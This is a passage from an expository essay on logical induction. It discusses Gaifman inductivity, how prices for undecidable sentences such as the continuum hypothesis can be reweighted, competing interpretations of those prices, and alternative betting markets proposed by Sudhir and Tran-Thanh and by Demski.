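The result about Con(m) extends to stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA comes to give prices near 1 to the claim that ZFC has no contradiction of length f(n) or less. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive on its own, because a reasoner could do as well by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. A logical inductor does better than that reasoner when a polynomial-time program lists a sequence of inconsistent theories.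 The price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n then tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by that day.

Similarly, if a program runs forever but the theory can't prove this, the limiting price of "this program halts" is above 0. Yet for any computable f, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical induction, applies this to the deductive process itself. If the process is consistent, a logical inductor comes to expect it to stay consistent for any specified period, however long.

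### Why confirming every instance doesn't bring certainty

In 1964, Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as the reasoner confirms all the instances, a requirement called *Gaifman inductivity*. Logical inductors don't satisfy it. For example, the price of every instance of "PA is consistent" tends to 1, but the price of the universal claim doesn't.

The same thing happens with observations. Suppose we add to PA a predicate F that no axiom mentions, and condition on F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. The price of "F holds for the next number" tends to 1, as it did for the run of "no" answers, but the price of "F holds for every number" stays below 1 by at least some fixed amount. It stays below 1 because PA is consistent with worlds where F holds for every ordinary number but fails for a nonstandard one, and uniform non-dogmatism gives these worlds a positive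 total probability.

The strict form of non-dogmatism that logical inductors satisfy contradicts Gaifman inductivity. PA can't prove its own consistency, so non-dogmatism requires the limiting price of "PA is consistent" to be below 1, while Gaifman inductivity requires it to be 1. Sawin and Demski showed that if a computable reasoner made an exception to non-dogmatism and became certain of universal claims whose instances can all be verified, it would make mistakes elsewhere.

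They wrote up their result in July 2013 after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's *New report* (2014). It concerns sentences of two forms:

- A *Π₁ sentence* has the form "for every x, F(x)", where a program can check F(x) for each x. "PA is consistent" is an example.
- A *Π₂ sentence* has the form "for every x there is a y such that G(x, y)", where a program can check G(x, y). An example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every x there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime.

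Suppose a computable process produces credences that converge, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and tend to 1 for every true Π₁ sentence. Sawin and Demski proved that its limiting credences in some short, true Π₂ sentences must be arbitrarily low. This is why no computable process can combine Gaifman inductivity with non-dogmatism and weak coherence.

A related theorem in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) helps explain the conflict. It assumes full coherence and a stronger requirement called the *Gaifman condition*. Under this condition, for every property F that the language can express, the probability of "some number has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has F. Together, the two assumptions force every sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 if it is true of the ordinary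 whole numbers and 0 if it is false.

The proof starts with simple sentences and adds quantifiers ("for every" and "some") one at a time:

1. Take "some number has F", where a program can check F. If the sentence is true, PA can prove it from an example, so its probability is 1. If it is false, PA can refute "at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has F" for each n. All these probabilities are 0, so their limit is 0 too.
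2. By coherence, the negation of each such sentence also has the correct probability. This settles all the Π₁ sentences.
3. Now take "some number has G", where G(x) is itself a Π₁ claim about x. The previous step gives each instance the correct probability, and the Gaifman condition extends this to the whole sentence. The same argument works for every further quantifier.

So a coherent reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition can't give any sentence of arithmetic a credence of 0.20, or any other value between 0 and 1. No program can approach this reasoner's credences either. If one could, we could describe the program and the limits of its outputs in a formula of arithmetic that picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists.

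Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and keep only coherence with what PA proves. Some programs can approach such probabilities in the limit, as a logical inductor does with its prices. But no program can compute them to arbitrary precision. If one could, it could go through all the sentences in order and add either each sentence or its negation to a list, always keeping the probability of the whole list above 0. The result would be a computable completion of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

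Mercier and colleagues call a probability "wholly unsatisfying" if a program can only approach it, because nothing guarantees how close the program is at any stage. With large-sample statistical methods, they point out, scientists can often say how fast the error shrinks. Their complaint applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices, although LIA's daily prices are computable and improve well before proofs arrive. It is most serious for undecidable sentences. We learn that a theorem's limiting price is 1 when its proof appears, but we can never learn the limiting price of "PA is consistent" from a proof.

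## How much of an undecidable sentence's price is arbitrary?

Two logical inductors over the same theory can converge to different prices for an undecidable sentence. For any number strictly between 0 and 1, some logical inductor's price for the sentence converges to a value as close to that number as we like. The proof starts with one logical inductor and changes its prices in a way that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

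### Disagreements that proofs settle

Logical inductors can also disagree temporarily about sentences that the theory proves or refutes. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, a forum post answering a question from Sam Eisenstat, gives an example using any logical inductor over PA and a list of sentences about that inductor's own prices. The nth sentence is in effect "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.50", so the first inductor's price for it on day n tends to 0.50. A second logical inductor allows its traders enough time to run the first one and see which sentences are true, so its price for the nth sentence on day n gets close to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false.

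Both inductors eventually give each of these sentences the correct price, because PA decides them all. But if we average the two markets, the price of the nth sentence on day n is near 0.75 when the sentence is true and near 0.25 when it is false. A polynomial-time trader can buy sentences priced near 75 cents, sell those priced near 25 cents, and wait for each one to be settled before trading again. It earns about 25 cents each time, so the average is not a logical inductor.

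We therefore can't rely on averaging to make new logical inductors. Conditional prices offer a better starting point.

### Copying a conditional trade

Conditioning a logical inductor on a consistent new axiom ψ gives a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *closure under conditioning* and prove it by showing how to copy any trade at the conditional prices using trades at the original prices.

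Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 50 cents, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 0.60. A trader in the original market can copy the purchase of one share of φ at 60 cents by buying one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and selling 0.6 shares of ψ for 30 cents. These trades cost nothing overall. If ψ is false, no share pays and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader gains 40 cents when φ is true and loses 60 cents when φ is false, as if it had bought φ for 60 cents.

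If a trader could exploit the conditional prices, its copy could exploit the original ones. The method works only if the price of ψ stays above some fixed positive number, which non-dogmatism guarantees in the long run.

Conditioning on an undecidable sentence F raises its price to 1, but it also changes the theory. To get a different price for F over the same theory, we can give more weight to the worlds where F is true without discarding the others.

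### Moving a price from 0.5 to 0.9

The following derivation, worked out here, borrows its method from the proof of closure under conditioning. Let P be a logical inductor, F an undecidable sentence, and r a positive rational number. Define a new market Q by setting the price of each sentence A to

Q(A) = [r P(A and F) + P(A and not-F)] / [r P(F) + P(not-F)],

where all the prices are from the same day. If r is greater than 1, worlds where F is true count for more.

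Suppose a trader buys one share of A in market Q. We can copy this trade in market P with two sets of orders:

- Buy r shares of "A and F" and one share of "A and not-F".
- Sell r × Q(A) shares of F and Q(A) shares of not-F.

The purchases cost r P(A and F) + P(A and not-F). The sales bring in Q(A) × [r P(F) + P(not-F)], which is the same amount by the definition of Q. So the copy costs nothing, and its gain depends only on which sentences are true:

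| World | Purchases pay | Sales cost | Copy's gain | Original's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F true, A true | r | r × Q(A) | r × (1 − Q(A)) | 1 − Q(A) |
| F true, A false | 0 | r × Q(A) | −r × Q(A) | −Q(A) |
| F false, A true | 1 | Q(A) | 1 − Q(A) | 1 − Q(A) |
| F false, A false | 0 | Q(A) | −Q(A) | −Q(A) |

The copy gains r times as much as the original if F is true, and the same amount as the original if F is false. If the original sells A, the copy reverses all its orders and the same relation holds.

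F has the same truth value in a given world every day, so we can add up the gains over all days and sentences. The copy's net worth in each world is either r times the original's or equal to it. The two markets use the same deductive process, so the same worlds are plausible in both. With r = 9, if the original's net worth never falls below −$10, the copy's never falls below −$90. If the original's plausible net worth has no upper bound, neither does the copy's.

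So if a trader exploited Q, its copy would exploit P. The copy still runs in polynomial time, because it only replaces each of Q's prices in the original's formulas with a short expression in P's prices. No polynomial-time trader exploits P, so none exploits Q, and Q is a logical inductor over the same theory.

If the limiting price of F is x in market P, its limiting price in market Q is

r x / (r x + 1 − x).

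When x is 0.5 and r is 9, this is 4.5/5, or 0.9. When r is 1/9, it is 0.1. In general, the odds on F are multiplied by r, so a suitable r brings the price as close as we like to any number strictly between 0 and 1.

The price of a decided sentence doesn't change. If the theory proves F, then x is 1 and the formula gives r/r = 1. If the theory refutes F, then x is 0 and the formula gives 0.

Changing the limiting price of an undecidable sentence F can also change the prices of other undecidable sentences. Assume that ZFC is consistent, and let F be "ZFC is consistent", which is then undecidable in PA. Raising F's limiting price from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the probability of every completion of PA that includes F by 1.8 and the probability of every other completion by 0.2. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then PA is consistent, so every completion that includes F also includes "PA is consistent".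 If "PA is consistent" had a limiting price of 0.6, then 0.5 of that price came from completions that include F and 0.1 from the rest. Its new limiting price is 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, which is still above F's.

Every result that follows from the criterion alone holds for both markets. For example, both give high prices to hard theorems before the proofs arrive, and both eventually give a price of about 10 cents to the claim that an unpredictable digit of π is a 7. Such results therefore give no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.9 as the price of F.

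### Two repairs

The derivation needs two repairs, because the prices in P can be incoherent on any particular day.

On early days, LIA might price both F and not-F at 0, so calculating Q would mean dividing by zero. But the two prices add up to 1 in the limit, so the denominator tends to a number no smaller than the lesser of r and 1, and is less than half that number on only finitely many days. We can give Q any prices we like on those days, because changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor.

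The formula can also give a price above $1. Suppose "A and F" costs $0.60 and "A and not-F" costs $0, while F and not-F cost $0.50 each. With r = 9, the formula gives 5.4/5, or $1.08. We cap the price at $1, as Garrabrant and colleagues do with conditional prices. If the original trader sells A for $1, the copy sells on terms equivalent to $1.08, so it does better than the original. If the original buys A for $1, it can't profit, so the copy can skip the trade.

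The copy's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it reduces its purchases gradually to zero as the uncapped price rises from 1 to slightly above 1. Garrabrant and colleagues halve the allowed loss each day, which limits the total loss to a dollar. The same schedule works here and limits the total loss to r dollars or one dollar, whichever is larger.

### Changing several prices together

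The same method works for any finite list of undecidable sentences. For k sentences, there are 2^k combinations of true and false, and exactly one of them holds in each plausible world. We give each combination c its own positive weight r(c) and set

Q(A) = [sum of r(c) × P(A and c)] / [sum of r(c) × P(c)],

with both sums over all the combinations. The copied trade now gains r(c) times as much as the original in worlds where combination c holds, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

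For example, suppose we want to lower the limiting price of "ZFC is consistent" from 0.5 to 0.2 and that of "PA is consistent" from 0.6 to 0.4:

| Combination | Old limiting probability | Weight | New limiting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both theories are consistent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only PA is consistent | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Neither is consistent | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Only ZFC is consistent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

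PA rules out the last combination, so its probability stays at 0 whatever its weight. We can bring the other three as close as we like to any three probabilities that add up to 1. In general, given any coherent probabilities for a finite list of sentences, we can find a logical inductor whose limiting prices are as close to them as we like.

### Choosing the price in advance

Reweighting can hit a particular target only if we know the original limiting price, and we usually don't. Another method builds the target into LIA. To make the price of an undecidable sentence F settle at a rational number a strictly between 0 and 1, we add one more trader to TradingFirm. This trader has no budget limit and orders a − p shares of F when the price is p, so it buys below a and sells above a.

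Consider this trader's average gain on one day, giving weight a to worlds where F is true and weight 1 − a to worlds where it is false:

a × (a − p)(1 − p) − (1 − a) × (a − p)p = (a − p)².

By this measure, the trader gains whenever the price differs from a. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, and the other traders together lose at most $2 in any plausible world, so the new trader's total gain is always below $3. Since F is undecidable, it remains true in some plausible worlds and false in others. The sum of (a − p)² over all days is therefore less than 3, so the price converges to a. The price can be 10 cents or more away from a on fewer than 300 days, although we don't know which days.

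The new trader's possible losses are also limited. If a is 0.9, for example, its gains in worlds where F is true stay below $3 and the weighted average is never negative, so it loses less than $27 in worlds where F is false. The firm's losses therefore remain finite, and the proof that LIA is a logical inductor still works.

We know this logical inductor's limiting price for the undecidable sentence F because we chose it. But we have to know that F is undecidable. If the theory proved F, the new trader would keep selling F too cheaply without running out of credit, and other traders could profit from it forever. Reweighting doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the limiting prices of decided sentences unchanged.

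### What every logical inductor must share

Coherence and non-dogmatism limit how arbitrary the price can be. Whatever the weights, the limiting prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, a sentence's limiting price is never higher than that of any sentence it provably implies, and only sentences that can be proved or disproved have a limiting price of 0 or 1.

Uniform non-dogmatism also limits how a logical inductor can price infinite lists of sentences. Over first-order logic alone, for any n of 20 or more, some logical inductor prices the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC below one in a million. But if ZFC is consistent, there is no single logical inductor whose prices for these conjunctions tend to 0 as n grows.

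For any finite list of arithmetical truths, some logical inductor over PA gives every sentence on the list a limiting price above 0.99. But every logical inductor over PA gives probability 0 to the completion that contains exactly the truths of arithmetic.

If this completion had a positive probability, the prices of longer and longer conjunctions of true sentences would fall towards that probability. So for some long enough conjunction C, more than half of C's probability would belong to the true completion. Given C, every true sentence would have a conditional limiting price above 1/2, and every false one below 1/2. A program could check each day which side of 1/2 a sentence's conditional price was on, and its output would eventually settle on the right answer. A formula of arithmetic could describe this procedure and so pick out exactly the true sentences, which Tarski proved impossible.

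Not every number between 0 and 1 can be a limiting price, because markets are computable by definition and there are only countably many programs, but uncountably many such numbers. A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses this to show that a weighted average of two logical inductors' limiting prices doesn't always give the limiting prices of a third. If the two sets of prices differ, they have uncountably many weighted averages, but there are only countably many logical inductors. The comment leaves open the case where the weights are rational or computable.

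### Comparison with a Bayesian's prior

Choosing r is much like choosing a prior, the credence that a Bayesian starts with before seeing any evidence. In the limit, P and Q have the same prices conditional on F and the same prices conditional on not-F. They differ only in the probability they give F. Two Bayesians differ in the same way if they start with credences of 0.5 and 0.9 in F but agree about how strongly every piece of evidence supports it.

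For ordinary claims, evidence can make such a difference unimportant. Suppose two Bayesians have these credences in the claim that a coin is biased, and then see a series of tosses that is 1,000 times as likely if the coin is fair. Their credences fall to about 0.001 and 0.009.

Proofs can't bring two different prices for an undecidable sentence F closer together. Every theorem the deductive process releases is true in every completion of the theory, so it has probability 1 given F and also given not-F. Theorems therefore give no reason to change a price of 0.5 or 0.9, however many the process releases. Adopting a new axiom could bring the prices closer, but the theory doesn't determine which axiom to adopt.

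The criterion restricts the choice of prior more than coherence does, since a coherent Bayesian may start with a credence of 0 in an undecidable sentence. But the choice can be harder to see, because a Bayesian states a prior openly, whereas the price in LIA may depend on the order in which someone listed the traders. *what are universal inductors again*, another forum post, describes a method that involves a similar choice. One starts with a logical inductor over infinite bit strings, uses a computable rule to match bits with sentences, and conditions on the bits that correspond to proved theorems. This gives a logical inductor over PA, ZFC or another theory. Many rules work, and closure under conditioning doesn't guarantee that they all lead to the same price for "PA is consistent". One could avoid choosing by treating the whole set of logical inductors as an imprecise belief, but each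 logical inductor still gives the sentence a single price.

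## What does a leftover probability on an undecidable sentence mean?

If one logical inductor's price for the continuum hypothesis settles at 0.40 and another's at 0.90, no proof will ever show which is better, so it is unclear what either number is a probability of. The same problem arises inside a single market, because traders who disagree about an undecidable sentence never find out who was right.

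### Two traders, each richer in different worlds

Suppose ZFC is consistent and the price of the continuum hypothesis (CH) in a logical inductor over ZFC has settled near 40 cents. Two traders have budgets of $10 each. One buys ten shares of CH for $4, and the other sells ten for $4.

| | Worlds where CH is true | Worlds where CH is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's money | $16 | $6 |
| Seller's money | $4 | $14 |

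ZFC can't settle CH, so both columns remain plausible forever. If it could, a proof would eventually rule one of them out. Neither trader is richer than the other in both columns, and neither goes bankrupt if each stops before its worst possible loss reaches $10.

If we rank the traders by averaging over the two columns, using the price of CH as the weight, the ranking depends on the number whose meaning is in doubt. At 0.40 they tie with an average of $10 each, because a trade at the market price has an average gain of zero when weighted by that price. At 0.90, the buyer averages $15 and the seller $5.

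Richer traders still have more influence, but their wealth is measured separately in worlds where CH is true and worlds where it is false. A bet that applies only if CH is true can lose money only in worlds where CH is true, so Budgeter lets the buyer risk up to $16 on such bets and the seller only $4. On bets that apply only if CH is false, the seller can risk $14 and the buyer $6. The buyer can therefore move prices conditional on CH more than the seller can, and the reverse holds for prices conditional on its negation. In the Kelly market, Ann became richer than Bob once the event had happened, whereas here the buyer is richer in worlds where CH is true and the seller is richer in the others.

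### Four readings and three cases

One could read a sentence's limiting price of 0.40 as the weight on completions in which the sentence is true, as a credence that it is true of the intended numbers or sets, as the chance that it will be proved, or as a resale price with no further meaning. How well each reading works depends on the example. Three are useful here: CH over ZFC, "PA is consistent" over PA (with a limiting price of, say, 0.80), and a free symbol b, which stands for the answer to a yes/no question that no axiom mentions.

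| Reading | CH | "PA is consistent" | Free symbol b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on completions | correct | correct, but includes nonstandard numbers | correct |
| Credence in the truth | needs one intended universe of sets | fits badly | fits, if the question has an answer |
| Chance of a proof | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Resale price only | incomplete | incomplete | incomplete |

### A weight on completions

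The coherence theorem implies that a sentence's limiting price equals the total probability of the completions that include it. This reading is therefore correct in all three cases, but it doesn't explain what the probabilities of the completions measure.

It suits a pluralist about sets, who thinks that many universes of sets are equally legitimate and that CH is true in some and false in others. For a pluralist, a 40% probability for CH is the weight that the market puts on universes where CH is true. On this view, there is no hidden fact about CH to be unsure of, so another logical inductor can use a different weight without being mistaken.

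Pluralism is harder to accept for the whole numbers. The completions that include "PA is inconsistent" have 20% of the weight, and in their models the supposed proof of a contradiction has a nonstandard length. A pluralist would have to treat these models as equally good versions of the whole numbers.

If the symbol b means "it rained in Paris yesterday", some completions include b and others include its negation. The total weight on the completions that include b can serve as an ordinary credence that it rained.

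### A credence about the intended numbers

A realist thinks that arithmetic describes one structure, the ordinary whole numbers, and that every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false in that structure. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a realist reading when they describe prices as beliefs, as they often do. They write that a logical inductor develops "conservative beliefs about independent sentences".

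A price of 0.80 looks too low for "PA is consistent". Someone who thinks PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers should also think PA is consistent, since true sentences can't contradict each other.

The remaining 20% is also hard to interpret. If PA were inconsistent, its shortest proof of a contradiction would have some ordinary length, such as a million symbols. But the limiting price of "the shortest contradiction has exactly m symbols" is 0 for every ordinary m, and infinitely many zeros don't add up to 20%. To read the 20% as the probability that PA is inconsistent, a realist would have to give up the usual rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them happens.

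CH doesn't raise this problem. A realist about sets can treat 0.40 as a prior credence in CH, although no proof from ZFC will ever give a reason to change it. Someone else might think that the whole numbers are definite but the notion of an arbitrary set is not. On that view, CH may be neither true nor false, so the credence may not be about anything. The reading works best for b, because it either rained or it didn't.

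### The chance of a proof

To introduce exploitation, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a person behind the market who must pay a dollar for each share of φ if and when the deductive process lists φ. This makes the price look like the chance that φ will be proved. They call the analogy "illustrative but incomplete", because a trader can exploit the market without buying any sentence that the theory proves.

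Undecidable sentences show why the reading fails. If shares paid only on proof, a share of CH and a share of not-CH would both be worthless, since ZFC proves neither. But a logical inductor's prices for the two sentences add up to a dollar in the limit, because exactly one of them is true in each plausible world. The same is true of "PA is consistent" and of b. (If someone later adds the weather report to the list of proved sentences, b resembles an ordinary bet, and the chance of a payout is the same as the credence that it rained.)

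Even the price of a sentence about provability isn't the chance of finding a proof. PA can express the sentence "PA proves that PA is consistent", so a logical inductor also has a price for it. PA can prove its own version of Gödel's second theorem, which says that if PA proves that it is consistent, then it is inconsistent. PA can also prove the converse, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. "PA proves that PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" are therefore equivalent in PA, and both have a limiting price of 0.20. But if PA is consistent, the chance of finding a proof in PA that PA is consistent is zero.

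A different market could make this reading correct. *Logical Share Splitting*, a forum post about using markets to reward people for finding proofs, lets traders exchange one share each of A and B for one share each of "A and B" and "A or B". In classical logic, a trader can therefore turn one share each of A and not-A into a worthless share of "A and not-A" and a share of "A or not-A" worth a dollar. If someone tries to pay for a proof or disproof of A by selling A and not-A together for 80 cents, buyers can make 20 cents without proving anything.

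The post therefore switches to intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume "A or not-A". A pair of shares then pays only if someone proves or refutes A, so its price can be less than a dollar. The writer explains in a reply that the pair should cost nothing if traders know A is undecidable. This market suits an intuitionist, for whom a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof. Another reply suggests keeping classical logic and selling shares in "A is provable" and "not-A is provable" instead. Traders can't exchange that pair for a dollar either, because logic alone doesn't guarantee that one of the two is true.

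### A resale price and nothing more

A formalist sees mathematics as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, so CH doesn't have to be about anything. For a formalist, 0.40 could just be the price at which a trader can resell a share of CH to the market tomorrow.

Counting only a trader's cash and the resale value of its shares is enough to explain why prices converge, since a trader can profit from swings by buying low and selling high. But it doesn't explain why the limits are coherent. Suppose CH and not-CH both cost 70 cents every day. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.40, but would have to pay $1.40 to buy them back. If only cash and resale value counted, the trader would never be ahead, and these prices could last forever. The logical induction criterion rules them out because it values the debt by what the trader would owe in each plausible world. Exactly one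 of the two sentences is true in each world, so the trader owes a dollar and is 40 cents ahead.

Non-dogmatism also depends on this valuation, since if the price of CH were near zero, a trader could resell a thousand shares for almost nothing. A formalist can accept the prices as the output of a rule, but the rule treats each sentence as if it were either true or false.

### Three complaints about logical induction

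Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market that values sentences differently. They agree that logical induction is more than a market in provability, because it values shares in worlds. A forum version of their work, *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, describes the effect as a market maker who will always exchange φ and not-φ for a dollar, even when φ is undecidable. (LIA has no such exchange rule. The same effect comes from the way the criterion values a trader's shares.)

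Their complaints are that logical induction:

- doesn't use the logical structure of "for every" and "some"
- takes a formal theory for granted without explaining why we should trust it
- doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

The complaint about structure is only partly right, because the theory proves that each instance, such as F(0), implies "some number has F". For every n, the limiting price of "some number has F" is therefore at least that of "at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has F". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that logical induction gives no information about how "some number has F" relates to its instances, because plausible worlds only have to respect "and", "or", "not" and the sentences proved so far. On any given day, a world can indeed make "some number has F" true while making F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on all false.

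The Gaifman condition, which is missing here, would make the first price equal to the limit of the others. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the prices in their own market can't always follow this rule either.

Their complaint about trust is harder to answer. They would like a formal theory to earn our trust by making money. The forum version says we should trust logic "because logic makes a lot of money on the market". A logical inductor over bare first-order logic partly meets this wish, since it gives a positive probability to all the axioms of ZFC together. But a trader who backs those axioms, like the buyer of CH, gains in the worlds where they are true and loses in the others, and no proof ever shows that the trader was right.

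On extending logical induction beyond formal logic, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that a logical inductor can learn from observations recorded with free symbols. They again object that this learning doesn't use the structure of "for every" and "some".

### Betting through a game

Some claims are easy to bet on even if nobody sets a date for the payout. "Bob will die" is verifiable, so a share can pay a dollar when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so a share can pay a dollar immediately, and its holder must return the dollar if Bob dies. But the twin prime conjecture is neither verifiable nor falsifiable in this way, because finding another pair of twin primes doesn't show that there are infinitely many, and no finite search can show that there aren't.

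We cannot reliably approximate such a sentence by checking more and more numbers. Suppose that on day n a share pays a dollar if the sentence is true when restricted to numbers up to n, and the holder returns the money the next day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample, the sentence "there is an x that is at least as large as every y". It is false of the whole numbers, which have no largest member, but true of the numbers up to n, because x can be n itself. The share would therefore be worth a dollar every day.

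Their solution treats a share as an option. Someone who owns "some x has F" may exchange it for "at least one of these numbers has F", for any finite set of numbers they choose. Someone who owns "every x has F" must accept "all these numbers have F" in exchange, for a finite set the opponent chooses. The players continue until no "some" or "every" remains, and then check the result by calculation.

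This is a version of a game that the logician Jaakko Hintikka used to explain the meaning of logical sentences. A Verifier defends the sentence and a Falsifier attacks it. For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier might name 1,000. The Verifier could reply with 1,019 and win a dollar, since 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime.

Traders on opposite sides of a sentence together put up the dollar that the winner of their game receives. If the sentence costs 70 cents, its negation costs 30 cents. Each trader is a program that decides both what to buy and how to play. As in LIA, the market combines all the programs and gives each a limited budget. But a trader now exploits the market only if its cash grows without limit, so unsettled shares don't count.

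Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state three results:

- No trader exploits the market.
- Every price converges.
- If some program can win as Verifier against every program that plays Falsifier, the sentence's price tends to 1. If some program can always win as Falsifier, the price tends to 0.

They call a sentence of the first kind in the last result constructively true, and one of the second kind constructively false.

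If "PA is consistent" is true, it is also constructively true, because the Falsifier has to name a number that encodes a proof of a contradiction, and no such number exists. According to the theorem, its price therefore tends to 1, whereas a logical inductor over PA always settles on a price below 1.

Conversely, a sentence's price in a logical inductor can tend to 1 even though no program always wins as Verifier or as Falsifier. An example is "for every program there is a number y such that, for every z, the program halts within y steps or is still running after z steps". This is true because each program either halts or doesn't, and PA can prove it, so its price tends to 1. But a program that always won as Verifier would have to name a large enough y for any program it was given. We could then run the given program for y steps and find out whether it ever halts, which Alan Turing proved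 that no program can do in general. No Falsifier program always wins either, because a Verifier with the right numbers built in can answer whatever that Falsifier names.

The theorem doesn't cover the price of a sentence like this, which is neither constructively true nor constructively false. The forum version suggests that the price may depend on the order of the list of traders. If so, this market is arbitrary in the same way as LIA, but for different sentences.

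The game suits a constructivist, for whom claiming that a number exists means being able to produce one. The players can only name whole numbers, so the game gives no price to the continuum hypothesis (CH), which is about arbitrary sets of real numbers and so isn't a sentence of arithmetic.

### A sentence that the game misprices

The theorem about constructive truth can't be correct as stated. The paper's definitions make the prices computable, so we can write an arithmetic sentence S that means "for every day there is a later day on which the price of S is below 50 cents".

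Suppose S is true. Then the Verifier can search past any day the Falsifier names and eventually find one with a low price. S is therefore constructively true, and by the theorem its price tends to 1. But then the price is below 50 cents on only finitely many days, so S is false.

Now suppose S is false. Then there is a last day on which the price is below 50 cents. A Falsifier with that day built into its program always wins, so by the theorem the price tends to 0. But then the price is below 50 cents on infinitely many days, so S is true. The theorem leads to a contradiction in both cases.

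The proof doesn't seem to account for stalling. It concludes that a trader's cash grows without limit if the trader buys a constructively true sentence whenever it is cheap and then plays the winning strategy. But the rules let a player pass indefinitely, so the Falsifier can avoid losing by never moving, and the trader may never receive its money.

A time limit wouldn't solve this, because an honest Verifier may need longer than any limit fixed in advance to find the right number. No other change to the rules could save the full theorem, since the argument about S works for any computable prices. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no computable daily payout can approach a dollar for every true sentence and zero for every false one if the sentences may have four alternating layers of "for every" and "some". The argument about S strengthens this result by showing that two layers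 are enough.

"PA is consistent" has only one layer, so this argument doesn't rule out a market in which its price tends to 1. Paying the holder a dollar immediately, as for "Bob is immortal", would remove the opportunity to stall. But, as explained in the forum version, traders would then hold cash they might have to return at any time, which makes it hard to tell who is solvent.

### Other payout rules, other logics

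In both logical induction and the game, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to a dollar because of how bets pay. In the forum post *Market Logic II*, Abram Demski argues that betting arguments for the laws of probability are often "rigged" in this way. A Dutch book can only show that the credences in A and not-A must add up to 1 if one of the two bets is certain to pay. An intuitionist, who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false, has no reason to grant this.

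Demski therefore starts with a market in goods that may have any value from 0 to 1 dollar and need never settle at either end. A trader can sell a good G that it doesn't own, but must set aside a dollar for each share as security. This position is worth a dollar minus the price of G, and it plays the role of not-G. The prices of G and not-G therefore still add up to a dollar, but "G or not-G" doesn't have to be worth a dollar. Its value depends on which contract we use for "or":

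- One contract pays whichever of the two goods has the higher price. The matching contract for "and" pays whichever has the lower price.
- Another contract for "or" pays the sum of the two prices, up to a dollar. The matching contract for "and" pays the amount by which the sum exceeds a dollar, or nothing if it doesn't.

If CH costs 40 cents, these rules give the following values:

| Contract | Classical worlds | Higher or lower price | Capped sum |
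|---|---|---|---|
| CH or not-CH | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| CH and not-CH | $0 | $0.40 | $0 |
| CH or CH | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| CH and CH | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0 |

Only the rules in the first column obey all of classical logic. In the second, "CH or not-CH" isn't certain, and in the third, buying "CH or CH" isn't the same as buying CH. Together, the last two sets of rules resemble Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Demski believes that these contracts can approximate any other in the class he considers, but he hasn't proved it.

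Shares in the earlier "Logical Share Splitting" market pay either a dollar or nothing, as its author points out in a reply, even though their prices can be anything in between. A price of 40 cents reflects a chance of a dollar, not a final value of 40 cents, so a share in "G or H" can't simply pay the higher of the two prices. The choice between these markets therefore depends on whether one thinks CH is definitely true or false. A realist does, and so has a reason to value bets in classical worlds. Someone who doubts it would need another argument for valuing them that way.

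Demski tentatively calls his system a logic of vagueness, for ideas that nobody has yet made precise. On this view, 0.40 might be the degree to which CH is true, given how vague the concept of a set is. But a price can also be low because of ignorance. Suppose "this remote digit of π is a 7" costs 10 cents. A contract on "it is a 7 or it isn't" that pays the higher of the two prices is then worth only 90 cents, although nothing about the digit is vague. Its value rises to a dollar once a calculation settles the digit. For CH, no calculation ever separates ignorance from vagueness. Demski says he would still like to know when such a market comes to treat its goods according to classical logic.

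A later post in the series, *Market Truth*, brings classical arithmetic back by adding a trader with infinitely more money than any other. This trader enforces the theorems of PA and classical logic on all the goods that represent sentences of arithmetic. The infinite budget ensures that a source of evidence never runs out of money. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh wanted a theory to earn its influence by making profits, and with an infinite budget PA doesn't have to.

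The post also considers defining truth as the limiting price, so that "CH is true" would have whatever price CH settles at. Demski doubts this definition because even the limit of rational deliberation could be wrong about some things. The definition would also give a truth value to every good on the market, including nonsense. Since some logical inductors price CH near 0.10 and others near 0.90, the degree to which CH was true would depend on which one we ran.

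## Does the construction show that credences should be sharp?

A logical inductor has a sharp credence in every sentence, even in the continuum hypothesis (CH), which ZFC can never settle. Someone who thinks that rational credences are always sharp might use this as evidence:

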